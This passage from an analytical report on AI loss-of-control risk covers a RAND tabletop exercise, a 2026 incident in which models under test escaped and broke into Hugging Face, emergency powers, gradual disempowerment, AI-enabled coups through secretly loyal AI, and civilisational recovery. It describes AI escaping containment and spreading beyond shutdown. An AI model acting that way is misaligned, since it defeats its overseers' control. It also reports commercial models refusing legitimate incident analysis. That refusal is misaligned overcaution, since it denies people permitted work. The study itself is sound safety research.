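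The measures that Vermeer left out improve the outlook, mainly in the early stages. If engineers find the AI while it is in a few known data centres, they can stop it with tolerable damage. Help from other countries would remove some of the largest obstacles to an internet shutdown, and advance warning would reduce the risk that a nuclear power mistook an emergency measure for an attack. But neither would reveal where the hidden copies were. Vermeer's conclusion still holds for an AI that had already spread widely and was prepared for a shutdown.

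### RAND's exercise

Vermeer's paper starts once officials know an AI is responsible. RAND also ran an exercise in which officials did not know this at first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

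Current or former senior officials filled 7 of the 50 places in the four sessions, current or former government staff filled 10, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. Everyone in the last session came from government, while 11 of the 12 people in the third were analysts.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

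The best response depended on who had attacked. If China had, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese military action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had, participants wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI had, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker could have ruled out the right response.

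Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down. Many machines belonged to private companies or came from abroad. Participants also wanted communications that an AI could not tamper with, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China set up before any crisis. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

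Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. This is weak evidence about what would really happen, because the designers had decided in advance how far the agents would spread, and participants had no detailed plans to test. The finding about attribution is more convincing, since it came up in all four sessions. Real officials might find attribution harder, because nobody would tell them the answer after a week. A hostile AI could also make its attack look like a foreign government's, and so turn the countries that most needed to cooperate against each other.

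### A real test at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI later confirmed. The incident prompted Amodei's warning about AI swarms and was a small but real test of defenders' response.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped staff notice the intrusion by connecting several signals that might have looked unimportant separately. They then removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. They found no sign of tampering with the company's public models and data. The attack ended two days after they detected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

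The intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not always happen before.

Investigators then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, which were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, according to Tom's Hardware. The models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days and did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

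Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and check a model that they can run themselves before they need one. It did not conclude that AI companies should drop their safeguards. Governments would have the same problem on a larger scale if their emergency plans relied on commercial models, which might refuse to help or become inaccessible during an internet shutdown.

Finding the source of the attack took much longer than stopping it. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used or who was running them. OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own on 21 July, about ten days after the intrusion. Stopping the models apparently took several days once they had reached the internet, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Tom's Hardware cites.

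This was an easier case than the one in RAND's exercise. Hugging Face could repair its systems without knowing who had attacked, because the repairs were the same whoever was responsible. A government deciding whether to blame another country would have needed to know. The attack also came from an American company, OpenAI, which admitted responsibility and could shut down its own testing systems. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A government that found a rival country's AI in its power grid would probably be harder to convince that the intrusion was unintended.

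The intruder does not seem to have sought lasting control, either. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said it had browsed data about cybersecurity and had not looked for anything that a human attacker could sell. The incident shows that a well-equipped company can remove AI agents from its own network within days. It provides much less evidence about removing an AI that was determined to stay, or that had copied itself to places where its developer could not switch it off.

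### Plans and emergency powers

A year before the intrusion, RAND had warned that governments were not ready for such events. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no shared way of recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They warned that containment might fail if an AI gained significant resources before anyone noticed.

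They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and keep track of large amounts of computing power. They also said developers should decide in advance who must act on a warning, practise responding, and prepare containment measures that work quickly. Governments should consider making developers report incidents, and should protect employees who raise concerns. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* partly addressed the detection problem by proposing seven warning signs, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators.

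Governments have made most progress on reporting. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, note that several recent laws and proposals in the United States and Europe now deal with loss of control. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the deadlines:

| Where | Incident | Deadline for reporting |
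|---|---|---|
| European Union (code of practice) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European Union (code of practice) | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The European code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI law. Reporting deadlines would help officials learn about an incident sooner. They would help less in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim did not know whose AI was responsible, because a developer can report only what it has discovered about its own models. Somebody would also need the authority and the means to act on a report and stop the AI.

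China has gone furthest in treating AI as a national emergency risk. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September set four levels of severity and describe what companies should do before, during and after an incident. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prepare for a catastrophe are underdeveloped.

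The United States has had a plan for major cyberattacks since 2016. A draft update from December 2024 includes a six-level scale whose highest level covers imminent threats to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives (Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). Such a plan could help coordinate the response to an AI that attacked computer networks. The government also published an AI Action Plan in 2025, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called it a high-level blueprint that left open how it would work and who would have the authority to act.

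In November 2026 American politicians proposed filling part of this gap. Recommendations published by California's governor would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require developers to have verified containment procedures. Three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act that would give the federal government emergency authority over models that posed a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that neither proposal is law, and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would justify using the powers. It advises companies to work out how they would disable each important AI system, how long this would take and what else would stop working, and then to practise the shutdown.

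The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed emergency powers that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The British government said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that it would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps. It also pointed to the AI Security Institute's research on loss of control and to a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI follow human goals.

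Governments can use all these powers only within their own borders, but the AI in Vermeer's scenario operates across them. Chatham House (2026) argues that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation on AI, and that better-designed summits will not change this. It suggests that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, and that a crisis could create a limited opportunity for it.

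Chatham House also recommends preparing protocols that international organisations can use without a new treaty, because waiting for a crisis would be risky if an AI could spread in days. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to financial shocks caused by AI. A United Nations office for digital technology could draw up similar procedures for incidents that cross borders. Neither body could order a government to switch off a data centre, but with agreed procedures, officials in different countries would at least know whom to call and how to confirm that they were not speaking to an AI.

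## Could people lose control of their institutions without any disaster?

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in "Gradual Disempowerment" that people could lose control of their future without an emergency that would trigger emergency plans. In their scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand more and more work to AI because it is cheaper or better, until people have little influence over the institutions they live under. No AI has to escape, attack anyone or plan a takeover. If people could never regain their influence, this would be permanent disempowerment.

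### Why institutions serve people

The argument begins with the fact that economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they need. People get some of this deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest comes about because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers who are fit to work, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that ruined its members would run out of people to pass it on. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after many men without a vote had fought in the First World War. Decades of campaigning mattered too, but it was hard to refuse people the state had needed so badly.

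Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of influence:

1. AI does more of the work, so institutions depend less on people.
2. An institution that neglects people therefore loses less by doing so.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind rivals that let AI decide faster and more cheaply.
4. Voting and other deliberate controls weaken too, because AI drafts the laws, runs the offices and produces most of the information that people use to judge them.
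5. Changes in one area speed up changes in the others. Rich AI companies can lobby for laws that favour automation, for instance, and media produced by AI can make the change seem natural.
6. In the end people cannot command resources or change decisions, and may struggle even to get food.

The early steps might involve people working with AI rather than AI working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, suggests that people working alone will first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in these teams let the AI's values replace their own, and the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people value, even though humans still nominally do it.

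### A state that no longer needs wages

A change in who pays taxes could change the pressure on a government. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year (an invented figure), mostly from taxes on workers' wages and spending. AI then replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies instead.

| Billions a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on workers | 80 | 10 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 0 | 80 |
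| Other taxes | 20 | 10 |
| Loss if half the workers strike all year | 40 | 5 |
| Loss if an AI company paying a quarter of the AI taxes leaves | 0 | 20 |

The government is as rich as before, but a general strike is now a nuisance rather than a disaster. One company can now do the government four times as much financial damage as half the workforce can. This gives ministers a new reason to side with the company when they have to choose between it and angry workers.

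The government's financial reason to spend money on people also weakens. If educating a child costs 100,000 and adds 400,000 to the child's lifetime earnings, a 30 per cent tax brings back 120,000, and the school pays for itself. If AI reduces the extra earnings to 40,000, the tax brings back only 12,000. The government might still fund schools because voters demand them or because ministers care about children, but it would no longer lose money by closing them.

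Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, and the evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil wealth has helped authoritarian governments stay in power. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is one. Strong institutions can therefore survive a change in where the money comes from, at least if they were in place before the change. But even the richest oil state needs people as soldiers, police officers and officials, and a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

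### Would people still own the machines?

Tom Davidson of Forethought set out several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. People with money can also choose which films, news and friendships to pay for, even if AI provides most of them.

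*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through human-owned companies, makes a similar point about politics. It answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership and voting rights protect people only if the state enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. In a fully automated economy, almost everyone would be in the pensioner's position. The defenders also doubt that formal authority guarantees real power. Britain's tax office collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. AI that served a ministry faithfully might similarly act in the name of its human ministers while giving them little say in what it did.

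The example of the King also supports the other side, because English kings noticed when they lost their power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If AI took power from today's leaders in a similar way, there would be open conflict, and the leaders would have strong reasons to resist.

A more formal reply comes from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which treats people and AI as two sides bargaining over resources. Let *h* be the share of output that people need, *d* the share that the AI would lose without their cooperation, and *k* the share that a conflict would cost it. Laws that rest on people's bargaining power protect them only while

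*d* + *k* > *h*

Suppose people need 5 per cent of output and a conflict would cost the AI 4 per cent. People are safe by a wide margin while the AI depends on them for 30 per cent of output, but not once that share falls below 1 per cent. Economic growth does not remove the problem if the AI wants the same land and energy as people, because it can outbid them.

This result applies to AI that bargains for itself, so we can infer little from it about AI that reliably does what its owners ask. It also does not cover cases where laws would still bind the AI after people had lost their bargaining power. Many societies protect people with little power, such as young children and the very ill, but the people who enforce those protections were once children and expect to be ill one day. An AI would not have those reasons to protect people.

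### Everyone, or nearly everyone?

Davidson's most important objection is that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China would also have to lose power. If their AI were truthful and did as they asked, it would warn them that they were losing control, and there would be few enough of them to agree on a response. He guesses that well-aligned AI leaving every human powerless is about ten times less likely than either a few people holding extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

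Critics of this view doubt that such a small group would cooperate, since rivals often fail to agree on how to share the gains even when they all expect to benefit. Some leaders might also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for life and AI takes over afterwards.

Davidson himself describes how people could gradually lose control to AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. Customers would prefer systems that flatter them and play down bad news, and companies would compete to supply them. People who objected would tend to use AI less, so their wealth would grow more slowly. Suppose this cautious group and everyone else each start with half of all wealth, and that their wealth grows by 5 and 15 per cent a year respectively. After 30 years the cautious group would own about 6 per cent of the total. They would be richer than before but have far less influence.

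He finds this possible but unconvincing, partly because millions of AI systems would meanwhile be working on the remaining alignment problems. He also expects a slow process to give people time to understand it and respond. That is a fair point, but people would be losing leverage throughout, and the evidence might become clear only when a strike or a boycott no longer mattered much.

Even if Davidson is right, his objection offers little comfort to most people. If a hundred owners of AI controlled everything, not all of humanity would be disempowered, because some humans would still be in control. But the other eight billion or so people might notice little difference between that and a world where no human was in control.

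### Seizing power with few helpers

A small group might also take power suddenly. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects would be best placed to misuse it. The authors warn that established democracies would be at risk too.

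The main danger is that plotters would need fewer people. As *AI-enabled coups* explains, even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and detained the country's president, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose each helper has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or warning someone, and that one refusal is enough to stop the plot. The chance that all *n* helpers cooperate is

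0.98^*n*

With 100 helpers this is about 13 per cent, and with 1,000 it is about two in a billion. With five helpers and AI doing the rest of the work, it is about 90 per cent. The formula exaggerates the difference, because real coups can survive some refusals and plotters choose their helpers carefully. But it shows that a government loses some protection against a coup when AI replaces people who can refuse.

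Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could provide those obedient helpers or remove the need for them. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly make AI loyal to them before other people installed it throughout the government and army. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them. They recommend inspecting AI for secret loyalties, sharing access to the best systems among several parties, and having governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

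In 2026 a coup would still need many people, because no country has robots that could hold a capital city without soldiers. Secret loyalties are probably the more urgent concern, since a developer could add them to an AI system years before anyone used them.

A human coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it to do the work and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI was misaligned, it might keep the power for itself.

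### Small harms and a final shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of AI catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and severe, like the takeovers most writers on AI risk imagine. An accumulating one develops through many smaller harms, none of which would threaten civilisation alone, until society is too weak to withstand a further shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the harms Kasirzadeh has in mind, which include manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological attacks, surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of people's rights.

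An example shows why this could be hard to notice. Suppose a country can withstand every shock except the kind that comes once in 100 years on average. Its chance of collapse over 20 years is about 18 per cent. If smaller harms weaken it until a once-in-ten-years shock is enough, the chance rises to 88 per cent, even though the shocks are no more frequent or severe. An inquiry into the collapse would probably blame the last shock and overlook the smaller harms that came before it.

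Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas Kulveit's could end with working factories and full shops. But the second could lead to the first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could cause mass unemployment, leaving people unable to afford basic necessities. A government that had lost its reasons to look after people would be less likely to help them.

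### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both scenarios leave out resistance. He says almost all the feedback in them makes things worse. He cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would change how AI spread in each place.

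These examples only partly support Jedlička. The Luddites failed, and the writers won protections because studios still needed them. Resistance is most likely to work early, while people can still do damage by withdrawing their labour. His wider point still stands, because a smooth, universal slide into powerlessness is only one of many possible futures and probably not the most likely. Violent conflict over AI is another, and it could bring some of the disasters that the gradual scenarios leave out.

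Democratic institutions have also stopped sudden abuses of power. When South Korea's president declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, lawmakers climbed fences to get into parliament and voted it down within about three hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later, and voters elected an opposition leader in June 2025. The court credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted, and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If the president had used robots he controlled instead of soldiers and police, he would not have faced that reluctance.

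Slow changes are harder for democracies to handle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei warns that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to pass a law. He heads Anthropic and is trying to influence those laws, but the delay is real. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of system that the first draft had hardly considered.

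Governments can move much faster when they recognise an emergency. In March 2020 the United States passed a $2.2 trillion relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Rivals can also cooperate. Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. In 1987 countries signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer, just over two years after scientists reported the hole above Antarctica.

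Those successes had some advantages that gradual disempowerment would lack. The danger was visible, and governments did not expect to gain much by letting it continue. A country that slowed its use of AI to keep people in charge might fear falling behind a rival, and the loss of control might never produce a single event that made front-page news. Institutions therefore look fairly strong against an attempted coup that still needs human helpers, but weaker against a change that brings benefits every year.

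### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies were by then arguing openly about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will pass authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

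Executives at rival companies objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, and that not all of them welcomed it.

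Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

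The two positions are closer than they sounded. Davidson, too, thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because people can be selfish and incompetent. The most important question is whether people could later take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that people would need to keep real decision rights, some way to replace the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Self-driving cars could pass this test, because a city that regretted allowing them could ban them, as long as enough people still knew how to drive. An economy in which AI decided everyone's income, a possibility Amodei raised in a 2024 essay, would be much harder to undo, because anyone who tried would depend on the AI for money.

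The quarrel also supports Jedlička's view that people will not be passive. Mills reported that some AI leaders feared that talk of a handover was feeding a political backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

### A British proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham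 wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact", and he will lead a new Cabinet committee on AI.

A letter from the AI Security Institute prompted some of this urgency. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement.

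The proposal is therefore better suited to containing a rogue AI system than to preventing a society from giving up control voluntarily. An AI tax adviser could follow its instructions perfectly, pass every independent check and report every fault while the government came to depend on a handful of AI companies for its income. Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future, but an agreement would need to specify which decisions they must keep and how they could take back the others. The G20 also works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so the compact would depend on the United States and China choosing to apply it to their own companies.

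## Could civilisation recover from a collapse?

If every other defence failed and civilisation collapsed, recovery would require the survivors to rebuild government, industry and trade. No worldwide collapse has happened, so the evidence about recovery comes from smaller disasters and from estimates of the resources survivors would have.

### Four recoveries

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied collapse for the Forethought Foundation, cites estimates that the Black Death killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europe's population in the 14th century. The plague did not damage fields, tools or buildings, and governments carried on. Workers were scarce, so the survivors could demand higher wages. Europe's population took about 200 years to recover, and England's took longer.

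The Second World War killed about 7 million Germans and 3 million Japanese. Economic output fell by about two-thirds in Germany and by half in Japan. But most of Germany's factory machinery had survived the bombing, both countries still had skilled workers, and the United States sent food and money. In Hiroshima some trams were running three days after the atomic bomb. By about the mid-1950s both countries had regained their pre-war output per person.

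The western Roman Empire took far longer to replace. The city of Rome shrank from about 1 million people to 30,000, as Kemp notes in *The rewards of ruin*. It did not have a million people again until the 1930s. But farming continued, monasteries kept some of the books, and the eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453.

Several states around the eastern Mediterranean had fallen in a similar way at the end of the Late Bronze Age, around 1200 BCE. Kemp gives estimated population losses of 40 to 60 per cent across Greece and up to 75 per cent in Babylonia. Villages and farming survived, but the Greeks stopped writing for about 400 years.

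These recoveries are hard to compare, because one is of population, another of output and a third of a single city. Still, death tolls do not explain the differences well. The Black Death probably killed a much larger share of Europe's people than the war did of Germany's, yet Europe's states survived it. Germany and Japan recovered fastest, but they had help from the United States, a rich country that the war had hardly damaged, and after a worldwide collapse there might be no such country.

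### Did ordinary people gain?

Luke Kemp, who studies why civilisations collapse, argues that past collapses often spared ordinary people or even helped them. He makes this case in his essay and at greater length in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Much of his evidence comes from skeletons, since taller people have usually had better food and less disease. Under the Roman Empire, people in Italy were 8 centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier growth had continued. After the empire fell, heights increased across continental Europe, and people had fewer cavities.

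Kemp suggests several reasons. Tax collectors no longer took grain, so people had more to eat and could grow a wider range of food. Many left crowded cities, where diseases spread easily. He also thinks estimates of ancient death tolls are too high, because archaeologists struggle to tell whether people died or moved away. The Syrian civil war, for example, displaced about 20 times as many people as it killed.

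The skeletons are better evidence about the survivors than about the collapse. If half of a population starves, the rest may have more land and taller children, but the people who starved don't benefit. Kemp's modern example has a similar weakness. He points out that almost every measure of well-being in Somalia improved after its government fell in 1991, and by more than in neighbouring countries. But a famine killed more than 200,000 Somalis in the first two years. Peace Magazine's review of Kemp's book, *Goliath’s Curse*, mentions the criticism that he unintentionally exaggerates both the harm governments do and the benefits of collapse.

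Kemp himself expects a modern collapse to be far worse than past ones. He proposes a "Somalia-Denmark rule", under which a collapse does more harm the more helpful the state was and the more people relied on it. About 90 per cent of Romans lived in the countryside even at the empire's height, while more than half of the world's people now live in cities. Modern states also have nuclear weapons. Davies (2024) notes in *From Regions to the World* that severe crises in the past were local, so people could often escape by moving. They could not escape a global collapse by moving.

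### The case for recovery

Rodriguez has made one of the most detailed cases that humanity would recover. Her work draws heavily on that of Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who later wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. Her main argument is that survivors, unlike early humans, would have tools, scrap metal and books, and would know that things like vaccines and electric motors are possible.

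Modern humans took 200,000 to 300,000 years to build an industrial society. Rodriguez guessed that survivors with these advantages would need 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She estimated the chance of natural extinction during that time at 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the human genus has existed. This gave her a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery.

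The weak point is the assumption that only a natural extinction could prevent recovery. People might also survive but never industrialise again. Rodriguez published the work as an unfinished draft and warned that parts were probably wrong. She had come to think permanent stagnation was more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for thousands of years. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* gives her estimate as roughly 90 to 97 per cent for a nuclear disaster that kills between 90 and 99.99 per cent of people, and adds that there has been very little research.

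In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) used the historical record to estimate how long each stage of recovery would take. Moving from hunting and gathering to settled farming typically took about 2,000 years, reaching a complex pre-industrial state took another 2,500, and reaching modern industry took another 500. The total is about 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500), assuming a favourable climate and survivors who have lost even farming. If farming survived, as it did in all four historical cases, recovery would take about 2,000 years less.

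Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial society is likely, because several regions reached that stage independently. He is much less sure that industry would return, since it arguably began only once, in Britain. Rodriguez responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that the Industrial Revolution spread too quickly for anyone else to industrialise independently. Neither view is easy to test with only one case.

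### How few people could start again?

Rodriguez estimates that repopulating the Earth would take at least 100 to 1,000 people to provide enough genetic diversity. As an example, she cites the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of some inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

She expects survivors to live in many separate groups, which would make it unlikely that all of them died out. If each of *n* groups has a chance *q* of dying out, and the groups fail independently, the chance of extinction is *q* to the power of *n*. Suppose there are 8 million survivors and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out:

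| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 or more would be as likely to disappear as the last two rows imply. She thinks the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

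All this depends on the groups failing independently. If a single event also had a 5 per cent chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 per cent, however many groups there were. A local drought would not affect groups on other continents, but a hostile AI might look for survivors on different continents at once.

A population large enough to avoid inbreeding may be much too small to rebuild industry. According to Jehn, 50 to 80 per cent of people in pre-industrial societies worked in farming. In a community of 1,000 with 500 workers, that would leave 100 to 250 for everything else, including building, toolmaking and medicine. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people it would take to restart an industrial economy.

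### Food after a nuclear war

A large nuclear war could also darken the sky. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the Earth for about ten years. In 2022 climate scientists estimated the effects on food supplies:

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
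| India and Pakistan, largest case | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the worst case, the world's crops would provide about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years after the war. Australia and New Zealand would do much better than most countries, though refugees would probably try to reach them.

The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat all the stored food in the first year, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. They also depend on how much soot would rise high enough to last, which is disputed. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would produce much less lasting soot than earlier studies had found.

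Trade matters most after the smaller wars. If people ate half of the grain that now goes to livestock, there would be more food for people worldwide after the smallest war than there was in 2010. But 255 million people would still go hungry, because they live in countries that cannot feed themselves. In the worst case, the same change in diet would hardly help, as the food supply would still fall by 77 per cent.

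*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models the worst case with and without trade, and concludes that trade and changes to food production could reduce the famine. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) reviews emergency foods for such disasters. Possible sources include seaweed, greenhouses, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. However, most of these need working industry, which a hostile AI might also have disabled.

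### Farming without electricity

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to harvests if electricity failed worldwide but the climate stayed the same. They used data on how yields of the four main crops vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery:

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall once stocks run out |
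|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The first year would be easier because farmers would still have diesel. Farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, and the researchers estimated that 147 million tonnes of diesel would be in storage. Losses would be worst where farming is most industrial, reaching 75 per cent in parts of central Europe, while most African countries would lose much less.

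These figures are probably too optimistic. They don't account for seed supply or farmers' inexperience with older methods, and they depend on people being able to make and distribute enough hand tools. Farmers would also need animals to replace tractors. Moersdorf and colleagues used a figure of one animal for every five hectares. At that rate, the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need about 300 million working cattle. There are more than 1.4 billion cattle, but few modern breeds are suited to the work.

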